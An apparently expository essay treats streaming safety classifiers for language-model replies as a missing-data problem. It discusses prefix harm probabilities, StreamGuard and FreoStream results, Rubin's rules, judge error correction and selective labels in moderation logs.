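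Reduced models are often impractical because a record with *d* values can have gaps in 2ᵈ different patterns, and Josse and colleagues point out that the optimal predictor may need a separate model for each. Streaming text has far fewer patterns because only the end is ever missing. A 400-token reply has 400 proper prefixes, counting the empty one, and a single language model can process them all.

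### When the missing text has a known distribution

*Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple imputation is hard to use when predicting a new patient's risk. The work grew out of a study of 3,532 breast cancer patients, about a fifth of whom lacked at least one of the measurements in the prediction model. Multiple imputation should use each patient's outcome to help fill the gaps, but a new patient has no outcome yet. It also typically requires the original patients' data each time a doctor wants a prediction. Mi and colleagues therefore recommend filling each gap with a single value from a regression, despite the usual objections to single values.

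The generator avoids both difficulties when it completes its own reply, because it needs no label and no past cases. Ordinary multiple imputation should also allow for error in the fitted imputation model, usually by drawing new parameters for each version of the data. This step is unnecessary here because the generator's parameters are known. Cai and colleagues' proof requires the model to have the correct distribution, and the generator does because it is the model producing the reply.

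It holds only if the operator reproduces everything that would have affected the rest of the reply. That includes the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results in the context, the length limit and the sampling settings. One such setting, *temperature*, controls how strongly the generator favours likely tokens. At temperature *τ*, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

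Suppose that a single token determines whether the overdose reply gives prevention advice or instructions, and that at a temperature of 1 the chances are 90 per cent for advice and 10 per cent for instructions. At 0.7, the chance of instructions falls to 4.2 per cent. An operator who served replies at 1 but sampled completions at 0.7 would underestimate the harm by more than half, even with the right model and unlimited samples.

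Companies that sell moderation separately from the generator often can't meet these conditions. They may see only the text and not know which model wrote it. They have to use a substitute continuation model, which brings back the ordinary problem that the distribution may be wrong.

### One realised label or many draws

In a training set of finished replies, every prefix already has one completion, the text that followed it. Sharma and colleagues used these completions when they copied each reply's final label back to all earlier positions. Copying a label is equivalent to sampling with *M* = 1 if the reply came from the same distribution as the sampled completions would and the same judge labelled it.

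Under those conditions, the two methods have the same target. For a prefix with harm probability *h*, a single label is 1 with probability *h* and 0 otherwise. Its mean is *h* and its variance is *h*(1 − *h*). The average of *M* independent labels also has mean *h*, but its variance is

*h*(1 − *h*)/*M*

For the overdose opening, *h* is 0.1. A single label has a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the quantity it estimates. Averaging the labels from 16 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.075.

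Replacing a single label with an average affects how noisy training is, but not what the classifier learns in the long run. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss is the same at every score, and the best score is still *h*.

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for the related task of steering a model toward better replies rather than halting bad ones. Their *prefix scorer* estimates the expected reward of the finished reply if the model continues from the current prefix, which is known in reinforcement learning as a value function. If the reward is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, the value function is the probability of harm. They showed that training on one realised reward per reply leads to a solution of the same problem as training on the exact expectation, as long as the replies came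 from that model. They were analysing FUDGE, a method from 2021, so learning this kind of average in advance is older than streaming safety classifiers.

Many draws may not justify the compute they require, though the formula suggests they do. A finished reply's label can be copied to all its prefixes with no further generation, while sixteen draws at each position of a 400-token reply require 6,400 completions. With the same compute, a developer could generate thousands of new replies and label each once, and the errors would average out across replies with similar openings. But the copied labels within a reply aren't independent. If the overdose reply in the training set happens to be harmful, every position in its harmless opening gets the same wrong-looking label of 1. Fresh draws help most when replies are scarce or when few of them share an opening.

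Mudgal and colleagues also show how to learn the average without completing any replies. Their method trains the scorer to make each score the average of the possible next scores, weighted by the generator's next-token probabilities, and uses a real reward only at the end of each reply. The training replies can come from any source, which would suit safety data sets assembled from many models. But the developer needs the generator's full next-token probabilities, and early scores depend on later scores that may be wrong.

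### Learning the average in advance

Kavumba and colleagues applied the sampling procedure directly to streaming moderation in StreamGuard, released in April 2026. They do all the sampling before deploying the classifier. They take training examples from four publicly available safety data sets and build a target for selected prefixes of each reply.

Four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) each write four remainders for a prefix at a temperature of 0.7. A whole-reply classifier from the Qwen3Guard family, in its stricter setting, then scores each of the 16 finished replies between 0 and 1. The target for the prefix is the mean of those scores, except at the final position of each reply, where it is the data set's own label. Only replies to unsafe prompts need sampling, because all the unsafe replies in these data sets answer unsafe prompts.

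A language model with one extra output layer then learns to predict the targets, using a cross-entropy loss. It outputs a score at every token, and the system halts a reply after two consecutive scores above 0.5. A perfectly trained model would let the opening about overdose through, even in a reply that was about to turn harmful, and would halt the reply after the sentence announcing the instructions.

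The classifier needs no completions at that point, so it is fast. In steady use on an Nvidia H100 processor, the 8-billion-parameter version took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, just under the 9.8 milliseconds that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took to generate a token. Smaller versions took between 2.4 and 6 milliseconds.

Sampling completions for the training data still takes a lot of compute, but the developers found they could skip most positions. A version with targets at only about every eighth token halted 93.1 per cent of harmful replies on time, compared with 92.6 per cent for the main version, and had almost the same rate of false positives. This is plausible, since one more token rarely changes how a reply is likely to turn out. *PGuard* also computes its loss only at annotated positions, though its labels apply to segments of text rather than possible continuations. Kavumba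 and colleagues tried other averaging rules and sets of continuation models, and kept the mean over four models because it gave the best overall balance.

#### Results against a boundary detector

The main comparison is with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learned from boundary labels. One test uses 813 unsafe replies with the first unsafe sentence marked. A halt is on time if it comes before that sentence ends and late if it comes afterwards. A second test counts false positives on XSTest replies, which are safe but share much of their wording with unsafe ones. The table gives percentages, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in its stricter setting.

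| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard, 1B | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 replies on time and missed about 24 fewer. The false-positive rates are effectively tied, since StreamGuard's varied by 0.3 points between training runs. In the middle pair, StreamGuard again caught more harmful replies but also flagged more safe ones, so some of that gain may come from flagging more replies overall.

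The two systems also differ in their base models and training data, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to the forecasting targets. Because StreamGuard's targets belong to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, the developers could reuse them to train other models. One was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the same family and size as the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. It halted 92.3 per cent of the unsafe replies on time, compared with 88.3 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and missed 4.7 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent. Their false-positive rates were nearly identical, at 7.2 and 7.1 per cent. The training data still differ, but this is better evidence for StreamGuard's training method than the headline comparison.

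The results are weaker evidence for forecasting itself, because in 91 per cent of the 813 replies the first sentence is already unsafe. A classifier can do well on these by reacting to the prompt or to that sentence. Only about 73 replies give it a chance to foresee harm from a safe opening, and the published figures don't separate them.

The experiments also don't show that averaging 16 draws improves on copying one label. Kavumba and colleagues left out Sharma and colleagues' system because it isn't publicly available, and none of their own variants trains on copied labels. Even a direct comparison on the same data wouldn't isolate the effect of noise. The replies in the data sets weren't fresh draws from the four continuation models, so the copied labels and the sampled averages could also have different means. StreamGuard's target is a harm probability averaged over four models. This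 makes the classifier usable with any generator but gives up the known distribution of a generator completing its own text.

On complete benchmarks, which test whether a classifier flags the right replies at any point, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The Qwen3Guard model of the same size that reads whole replies scored 83.6. It appears to be the judge that produced StreamGuard's training targets. A classifier trained on a judge's scores will tend to learn the judge's mistakes too, so there may not be much left to gain without a better judge.

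### Writing one summary of the future

The second check in *FreoStream* (June 2026) predicts how a reply will continue while it is still being written. To limit the work this takes, the check runs only after the ordinary streaming classifier has flagged the reply, and it writes a short summary of the likely continuation instead of full completions.

Both parts run on models with 0.6 billion parameters, so the developers had to use larger models to train the second check. They ran a streaming classifier over existing replies and kept those it flagged, including many harmless ones. GPT-4o used the text before the flag to summarise the most likely continuation of each reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summary with the actual continuation, and the developers discarded poor matches. GPT-4o then wrote reasoning that led to the known correct verdict. This produced 6,240 training examples.

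In missing-data terms, the summary is a point imputation. The instructions tell GPT-4o to prefer high-probability outcomes to rare ones. A single likely future can mislead, as Josse and colleagues' example suggests. Suppose that 40 per cent of continuations give prevention advice, 30 per cent describe one method of harm and 30 per cent describe another. The most likely kind of continuation is safe, but 60 per cent of continuations are harmful. Discarding summaries that didn't match the real continuation probably adds to the problem, because it removes many cases where the future was hard to predict.

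Even so, the second check cut the share of harmless cases wrongly blocked from 28.7 to 7.2 per cent with GPT-4o as the generator. The largest drop was on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, one of the four collections, from 50.42 to 11.56 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, the average fell from 20.87 to 9.37 per cent.

A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that read the entire GPT-4o reply wrongly flagged 17.09 per cent of the harmless cases, compared with 28.37 per cent for the streaming version of the same size. Reading the real remainder lowered the false-positive rate by about 11 percentage points, while FreoStream's check lowered it by more than 21. A predicted summary can't contain more information about the remainder than the remainder itself, which suggests that much of FreoStream's improvement comes from the reasoning step or its training examples rather than from looking ahead. The comparison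 is rough because the two Qwen classifiers were trained differently.

The second check hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o, the success rates for three of the four kinds of attack were identical with and without it, and the fourth differed by three replies out of 157. The check couldn't lower these rates because it can overrule a halt but can't start one, so an attack that gets past the first classifier never reaches it. It could have let many more attacks through by overruling correct halts, but it rarely did.

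The check also takes time. It can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the generator keeps running, so a service that shows text immediately may display more harmful material before generation stops. The attack figures don't measure that delay.

A service could combine FreoStream's trigger with StreamGuard's averaging by sampling full completions only after a fast classifier flags the text. In the 400-token example, one flag a quarter of the way through would require 16 completions of 300 tokens each, or 4,800 tokens, compared with 60,800 for sampling after every sentence. The completions would come from the correct distribution if the generator wrote them under the same settings as the reply. The service would have to hold the text back while it generated the completions, and it would still miss any attack that the fast classifier did not flag.

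## How uncertain the forecast is

Suppose a fast classifier flags a reply, the service samples 16 completions of the prefix, and the judge labels four of them harmful, giving an estimated harm probability of 0.25. This estimate is uncertain, because another 16 completions would probably have given a different one. Sampling more completions would make it more precise, but wouldn't settle whether this particular reply will turn out harmful.

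The *standard error* measures the typical size of the sampling error. For *M* independent completions it is

√(*ĥ*(1 − *ĥ*)/*M*) = √(0.25 × 0.75/16) ≈ 0.11

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 75 completions, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,875. If the estimate is still 0.25, about one reply in four with this prefix turns harmful, but the estimate doesn't show whether this reply will. *ProbGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about early checks. It criticises Li and colleagues' monitor for using only the tokens the generator chose, since the probabilities of the other tokens carry information about how the reply might continue.

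Sampling error matters most when the harm probability is close to the halting threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a single check with 16 completions would reach it by chance about 3 per cent of the time when the true harm probability is 0.25, and 44 per cent of the time when the true probability is 0.45. A service with a limited budget could therefore start with 16 completions and sample more only when the first estimate is borderline. The standard error formula is unreliable when no completion is harmful, because it then gives zero however few completions there are.

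### Rubin's rules for a rate over many replies

An operator auditing its classifier might instead want to know what share of its halts were false. This share is a property of a population of replies, and statisticians developed multiple imputation to estimate such quantities.

The operator completes every halted reply, calculates the share of false halts, and repeats the process to get *m* completed data sets. Rubin published rules for combining such results in 1987, and van Buuren's textbook derives them in the section *Why and when multiple imputation works*. If data set *j* gives the estimate *Q*ⱼ with variance *U*ⱼ (the square of its standard error), the rules are:

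- The pooled estimate is the mean, *Q̄* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *Q*ⱼ.
- The within variance is the average of the separate variances, *W* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *U*ⱼ. It reflects the limited number of replies in the audit.
- The between variance is *B* = (1/(*m* − 1)) Σⱼ (*Q*ⱼ − *Q̄*)². It reflects the missing text.
- The total variance is *T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*. The extra *B*/*m* allows for the fact that *m* is finite.

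In a made-up audit, five continuation models each complete the same 1,000 halted replies once. The judge passes 18, 20, 22, 19 and 21 per cent of the finished replies, so the pooled share of false halts is 0.20. Each share *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/1,000, and these average *W* = 0.00016. The spread between the five shares gives *B* = 0.00025. The total variance is then

*T* = 0.00016 + 1.2 × 0.00025 = 0.00046

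The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.021. An operator who treated the completions as real text would use *W* alone and get 0.013.

The 95 per cent confidence interval widens by more than you would expect from those two figures. It would run from about 0.175 to 0.225 without the between variance, but including that variance widens it to about 0.15 to 0.25, partly because Rubin's method also allows for the uncertainty in estimating *B* from only five data sets. Missing text accounts for 65 per cent of the total variance. Van Buuren warns that when this share exceeds 50 per cent, the imputation model influences the result more than the analysis of the completed data does.

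Auditing more replies would reduce the uncertainty only slightly. If the operator audited 10,000 replies and the spread between models stayed the same, *W* would fall to a tenth of its value, but the standard error would fall only from 0.021 to 0.018.

#### Why the rules fit a single prefix badly

The operator can apply the rules to a single reply. In the example with four harmful completions out of 16, each completion gives an estimate of 0 or 1. If the judge is reliable, that estimate has zero variance because a finished reply has a definite label. *W* is then 0, *B* is 0.2, and the total variance is 0.2125, for a standard error of 0.46. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about how the reply will end, and sampling more completions shrinks only the *B*/*m* part.

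The arithmetic is correct, but the usual interval of about two standard errors on each side runs from well below 0 to well above 1. The reply's label can only be 0 or 1, so the interval rules out neither value. *Descriptive statistics after MI* notes that Rubin's rules suit proportions in large samples, where the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, and recommends transforming other statistics before applying the rules. No transformation makes a single yes-or-no label approximately normal. For one prefix, the service should report the harm probability and its sampling error separately.

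### One continuation model or several

The audit used five continuation models. It would be simpler to run one model five times, but then *B* would usually be too small.

Ordinary multiple imputation draws new parameters for the imputation model before each round of filling in, so *B* includes uncertainty about those parameters. *Maximum Likelihood Multiple Imputation* (von Hippel and Bartlett, 2021) studies a faster method that uses the single best estimate of the parameters in every round. Its pooled averages are sound and slightly more precise than those from the ordinary method. But Rubin's formula gives variances that are too small on average, which is why statisticians have called the method "improper".

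Running one substitute continuation model five times is much like this faster method. If the model ends replies safely more often than the generator would, it does so in every round, so *B* measures only the randomness of the draws and not this error. Suppose the pooled share is again 0.20, but the model gives each halted reply either a 2 per cent or a 98 per cent chance of a safe ending. *B* would then be about 0.00002, and the standard error would be about 0.014 instead of 0.021.

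Von Hippel and Bartlett offer three corrected formulas for the fixed-parameter method. The one that needs the fewest assumptions requires resampling the original data, refitting the imputation model to each resample, and imputing each resample twice. Retraining a large language model dozens of times for an audit is impractical, but an audit can use several existing models instead.

The spread among five models is an imperfect measure of the forecast's uncertainty. The models an operator happens to have available aren't random draws from the range of plausible models, and if they learned from similar data, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Five models are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Even if they were random draws from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation between models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 3 times the estimate.

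#### How much the choice of model matters

Kavumba and colleagues provide some evidence that the differences between continuation models matter. They trained versions of StreamGuard on targets from different sets of continuation models, then tested each version. The percentages for on-time, late and missed halts come from the same 813 unsafe replies as before, and the false positives come from the safe XSTest replies.

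| Continuation models | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-model mix, 16 completions | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Two-model mix, 32 completions | 90.3 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B alone | 93.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 85.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Switching from Llama to Qwen completions lowered the on-time rate by 7.9 percentage points, or about 64 replies. This drop is nearly three times StreamGuard's 2.7-point lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. It is also much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen). The difference in false positives is too small to interpret, since those rates varied by 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs.

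The lower on-time rate would make sense if Qwen recovered from dangerous openings more often, for example by refusing partway through, because its targets would then be lower. Kavumba and colleagues warn against continuation models that refuse too much, but they don't report how often each model refused.

The two-model mix used twice as many completions as the four-model mix but still halted fewer replies on time. Extra completions reduce sampling error, so this suggests sampling error wasn't the main limitation. Variety among the models may have helped, or the four-model mix may just have contained better models.

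StreamGuard's targets also don't show differences between models. If four of 16 completions are harmful, the target is about 0.25 whether one came from each of the four models or two came from each Llama model and none from Qwen. If the second pattern persisted with more sampling, the harm probability would be about 0.5 for a generator that behaved like Llama and close to 0 for one that behaved like Qwen. Four completions per model are too few to distinguish this pattern from chance, but an operator who sampled more could average each model's results separately and treat a large gap as a warning.

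#### When the generator completes its own replies

When the continuation model is the generator itself, run with its original settings, there is no model uncertainty, so repeated draws from it give the correct *B*.

Rubin's formula can then be too cautious. *W* is calculated as if each reply had one randomly chosen ending, but averaging several endings removes some of that randomness. In an extreme case, every halted reply has exactly a 20 per cent chance of a safe ending. With five completions for each of 1,000 replies, the pooled share has a true standard error of about 0.006 as an estimate of the long-run rate, whereas Rubin's rules give 0.019. The general problem is a mismatch between the imputation model and the analysis, which *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* (2019) notes can bias Rubin's variance in either direction.

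If the operator only wants to know how many of these 1,000 replies would have ended safely, there is no wider population to generalise to, so *W* drops out of the variance, leaving (1 + 1/*m*)*B*.

### Pooling probabilities or pooling verdicts

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1 rather than a label. The service can average the scores, or turn each score into a verdict and calculate the share that are harmful. Suppose all 16 completions score 0.4 and the judge's cut-off is 0.5. The average score is 0.4, but the share of harmful verdicts is 0. If the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that 40 per cent of the replies it scores at 0.4 are harmful, then the correct harm probability is 0.4 and counting verdicts underestimates it.

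A majority vote loses more information. In the overdose example, one continuation in ten gives instructions, so a majority of sampled completions will almost always be safe, and sampling more makes a "safe" verdict even more likely. A vote effectively sets the threshold for halting at 0.5, so an operator who wanted to halt at a 10 per cent risk of weapon-making instructions couldn't use one.

*Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* compares a related pair of methods for predicting which heart patients would die within two years, using data on 1,053 patients, half of whom had gaps in their records. One method repeatedly imputes the missing values, fits a model, and predicts each patient's risk, then averages the predictions. The other uses Rubin's rules to average the models' coefficients, then predicts from the resulting single model.

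The two methods were equally accurate, but averaging predictions gave more stable results than averaging coefficients. The researchers ran each analysis ten times and measured the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a patient's predicted risk across runs. With one imputation, the gap was 20.6 percentage points for patients with missing data. With 1,000 imputations, it fell to 0.8 points with averaged predictions and 6.5 points with averaged coefficients.

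Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with missing data, because the first method also averaged over different splits of the patients into training and test groups. Averaging coefficients left a gap of 6.9 points even for patients with complete records. The figures for averaged predictions are still a useful guide to how many imputations an individual forecast needs. The researchers recommend around 1,000, whereas most clinical studies used five to ten. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) caution more broadly that advice about missing data mostly comes from work on estimating parameters and doesn't necessarily apply to predictions for individuals.

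In the heart study, the mean and the median of a patient's predictions gave almost the same result because the predictions were spread fairly evenly around a central value. But scores for completed replies are likely to cluster near 0 and 1, in which case the median behaves like a majority vote. If six of 16 completions score 0.95 and ten score 0.05, the median is 0.05 and the mean is 0.39.

#### Mean, median, maximum and minimum

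Kavumba and colleagues tested five ways of turning the 16 scores for a prefix into a training target, including one they call the "Beta mean". The columns are the same as in the previous table and describe the trained classifier rather than the sampled estimates.

| Rule | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Beta mean | 90.3 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
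| Median | 90.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Maximum | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Minimum | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The maximum caught more unsafe replies on time than any of the other four, but it also flagged more safe ones. For a prefix with a harm probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 16 completions is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. The overdose opening would therefore usually get a target close to 1. With 100 completions it almost always would, so the target depends on the number of completions sampled as well as on the prefix. On the standard tests of whether a classifier flags the right replies, the maximum had the lowest average F1 of the five, 79.0 compared with 81.9 for the mean.

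The minimum has the opposite fault, because a single safe completion lowers the target. Even when the harm probability is 0.95, all 16 completions are harmful only 44 per cent of the time. This fits the large number of late halts.

The mean's on-time rate was only 2.5 points better than the median's, and the median's rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, so the evidence for the mean is weaker than it looks in the table. A better reason to use the mean is that it estimates the probability of harm, so an operator can set the threshold anywhere.

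### Errors that every completion shares

The calculations so far assume the judge's labels are correct. If the judge makes the same mistake on every completion, neither *W* nor *B* will show it.

The size of the effect depends on the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful replies it labels harmful, and its *specificity*, the share of safe replies it labels safe. With unlimited completions, the estimated harm probability approaches

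sensitivity × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*)

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports the counts needed to calculate both rates for one grader over 5,000 decisions, each about one reply and one category of harm. Human labellers found harm in 146 of them. The grader missed 76 of those and raised 233 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 48 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. If a judge with these error rates assessed the overdose reply just after the sentence announcing the instructions, when the true harm probability was 0.95, the estimate would settle at about 0.46. A service with a threshold of 0.5 would let the reply continue, however many completions it sampled.

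The same problem can undermine the audit. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 90 per cent, a measured false-halt share of 0.20 would correspond to a true share of 0.125, which is 3.5 standard errors below the measured share and outside the interval of 0.15 to 0.25. Comparing the five continuation models wouldn't reveal the error, because the judge would distort all their results in the same way and shrink the measured differences between their shares by a fifth.

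#### Correcting for the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a measured share using a sample of replies that people have also labelled. Applied to the share of false halts, their formula is

true share = (measured share + sensitivity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the audit, this is (0.20 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 0.125. In their simulations, the judge accepted 90 per cent of correct answers and rejected 70 per cent of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test items, uncorrected 95 per cent confidence intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Their method's intervals, which used 200 human-labelled items, contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

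The correction makes the result less precise because the operator must also estimate the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues assume that the test items are complete, but Rubin's total variance can replace the ordinary variance in their formula. With 100 human-labelled harmful replies and 100 safe ones, the standard error of the audit's result rises from 0.021 to about 0.043. Their rule for allocating labels would assign about 160 of the 200 to harmful replies, since most halted replies are harmful, and reduce the standard error to 0.038. At that point, better information about the judge would help the operator more than additional completions.

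The human-labelled sample doesn't need the same proportion of harmful replies as the audit, which helps because halted replies contain far more harm than ordinary ones. But the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, and its mistakes often depend on the content. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the 76 missed cases involved educational or explanatory framing, which is how the overdose reply begins. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

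Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese-language replies, many of them to disguised prompts. No judge was best on every measure. Some of the disguises were acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines or phrases. All seven judges caught a smaller share of unsafe replies under both kinds of acrostic tested, so a panel of them could wrongly agree that such a reply was safe. An operator correcting for judge error should therefore take its human-labelled sample from completions of its own halted replies, and estimate error rates separately for each type of content where it has enough labels.

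## When halted replies are not missing at random

A moderated service logs its replies, and each entry might hold the prompt, the text generated, the classifier's scores and the reason generation stopped. Developers use these logs to train the next classifier and to estimate how often the current one is wrong. Both tasks need labels for finished replies, but halted replies have no endings for a judge to label.

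Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done after release. A model trained on released defendants estimates the risk among people courts were willing to release, which may differ from the risk among all defendants. Similarly, a classifier trained on finished replies estimates the chance of harm given the text and the fact that the reply finished. How much this differs from the harm probability depends on why the other replies did not finish.

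### Why a reply has no ending

Suppose a reply stops after *t* tokens, and write *r* for the remainder that would have followed. The ending is missing at random if, for every possible *r*,

*P*(stop at *t* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *r*) = *P*(stop at *t* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ)

Halted replies are missing at random only if two replies with the same prompt and prefix have the same chance of being stopped at that point, even if they would have ended differently.

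A classifier with a fixed threshold passes this test if it computed its score from text in the log. So does a probe that uses the generator's activations, because the generator computes those from the same prompt and prefix. Either can fail the test if the log omits some of the text behind the score. Suppose a privacy rule lets the service keep only a topic label, such as "medicine". The classifier halts medical replies that are starting to give harmful instructions, so the missing endings are worse than the finished ones on the same topic, and the log contains nothing that accounts for the difference.

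When a user stops a reply for private reasons, the rest of the reply is still missing at random, provided the log contains the generator's whole context and the judge labels the text alone. The user hasn't read the rest, and the generator draws each token from a distribution that depends only on its context. Once that context is known, the user's reasons add no information about the text that would have come next. The same argument doesn't work for bail decisions, because whatever a court notices about a defendant may well be related to what the defendant does later.

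The missing-at-random assumption also fails for streamed replies when the label depends on who is asking. Suppose 100 people ask how to open a certain lock and get replies that begin identically. Twenty of them plan a burglary, and the judge labels a reply harmful only if it went to a burglar, which it determines from the user's later messages. Half of the burglars and a tenth of the other users press stop and leave once they see the step they need. The judge then has no label for 18 replies, 10 of which (56 per cent) are harmful. Of the 82 finished replies, 10 (12 per cent) are harmful. An analyst who assumed that the labels were missing at random would estimate that 12 per cent of the halted replies were harmful too.

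Human reviewers who can stop a reply raise the same issue. A reviewer might see that an account has two earlier warnings, which the log of replies doesn't record. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) classes labels as missing not at random when the decision depends on unrecorded factors that are also related to the outcome. The warnings fit that description if the judge considers the user's history. They also fit it if the generator had access to the history, perhaps through a memory feature, because the history could then have influenced the rest of the reply. If neither the judge nor the generator used the history, the reviewer's extra knowledge doesn't cause this problem.

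Length limits can bias estimates of harm, depending on how the analyst treats the cut replies. The limit applies to the number of tokens, which the log records, so the ending is missing at random given all the text up to the cut. But if a developer discards the cut replies and uses the finished ones to label earlier prefixes, whether the opening sentence has a label depends on the length of the unseen remainder, which may be related to harm. In the overdose example, one continuation in ten gives instructions. If half of the instructions run past the limit and all the prevention advice fits within it, 5 harmful and 90 safe replies remain out of every 100. The estimated probability of harm at the opening would then be 5.3 per cent instead of 10.

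Discarding replies that the classifier itself halted is worse. If the classifier stops every overdose reply that announces instructions, all the finished replies with that opening are safe, so the harm probability appears to be zero.

A real log will contain several of these causes, and their proportions will change whenever the service updates its classifier. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) compared 15 ways of handling missing values in tables of data about people, such as medical records. Their 29,736 experimental runs included some with mixed missingness mechanisms and some where the mechanism changed between training and testing. No method was best throughout. A moderation log should therefore at least record what stopped each reply, so analysts can treat a user's stop differently from a classifier's halt.

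### No finished replies above the threshold

To recover the labels of halted replies, standard corrections need *overlap* as well as the missing-at-random condition. Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that selective labels often violate overlap even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from.

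Under a fixed threshold, a reply's chance of finishing is 1 if its score stays below the threshold and 0 once it goes above, so there is no overlap for halted replies. A model fitted to the finished replies can make predictions for halted ones only by extrapolating from lower scores. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both missing at random and strict overlap to give exact estimates of an algorithm's performance.

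Lenders have a similar problem with rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes lenders' usual response, *reject inference*, which imputes the missing outcomes by methods such as reweighting or extrapolation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the decision-makers' judgement to fill in missing outcomes. When experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the method records the experts' prediction as the true outcome. The researchers tested it on the first referrals of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which cases to investigate. The added labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because workers were nearly certain about few of the cases they screened out. The researchers also built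 an artificial version of the data in which workers confidently and correctly screened out many cases. A model trained only on the investigated cases in this version did poorly on the others, and tests confined to investigated cases didn't reveal the problem.

The moderation equivalent would be to label every halted reply harmful. This needs no extra text, but the assumption behind the method doesn't carry over. Agreement among many experienced call workers is some evidence that they are right, whereas a classifier with a fixed threshold always produces the same output for the same text, so its consistency is no evidence that the output is correct. If a fifth of its halts are false, a classifier trained on these labels will learn to repeat those errors.

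### Patients who never get the confirming test

Medical researchers have dealt with missing labels of this kind for decades. To measure the accuracy of a quick test, they compare its results with those of a more reliable one, the *reference standard*. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, explains why some patients get only the quick test. For example, doctors use a scan for spreading cancer to decide where to take a biopsy, so they have no site to biopsy when the scan is clear. Leaving out the unverified patients then biases the estimates of accuracy, which is known as *partial verification bias*.

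The bias can be very large. *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias* (Harel and Zhou, 2005) discusses a study of diaphanography, which tests for breast cancer by shining light through the breast.

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, cancer | 26 | 7 |
| Verified, no cancer | 11 | 44 |
| Not verified | 30 | 782 |

Of the 33 verified patients with cancer, 26 had tested positive, which suggests a sensitivity of 79 per cent. But doctors verified 55 per cent of the positive results and only 6 per cent of the negative ones, so most of the cancers the test missed would have been among the unverified patients.

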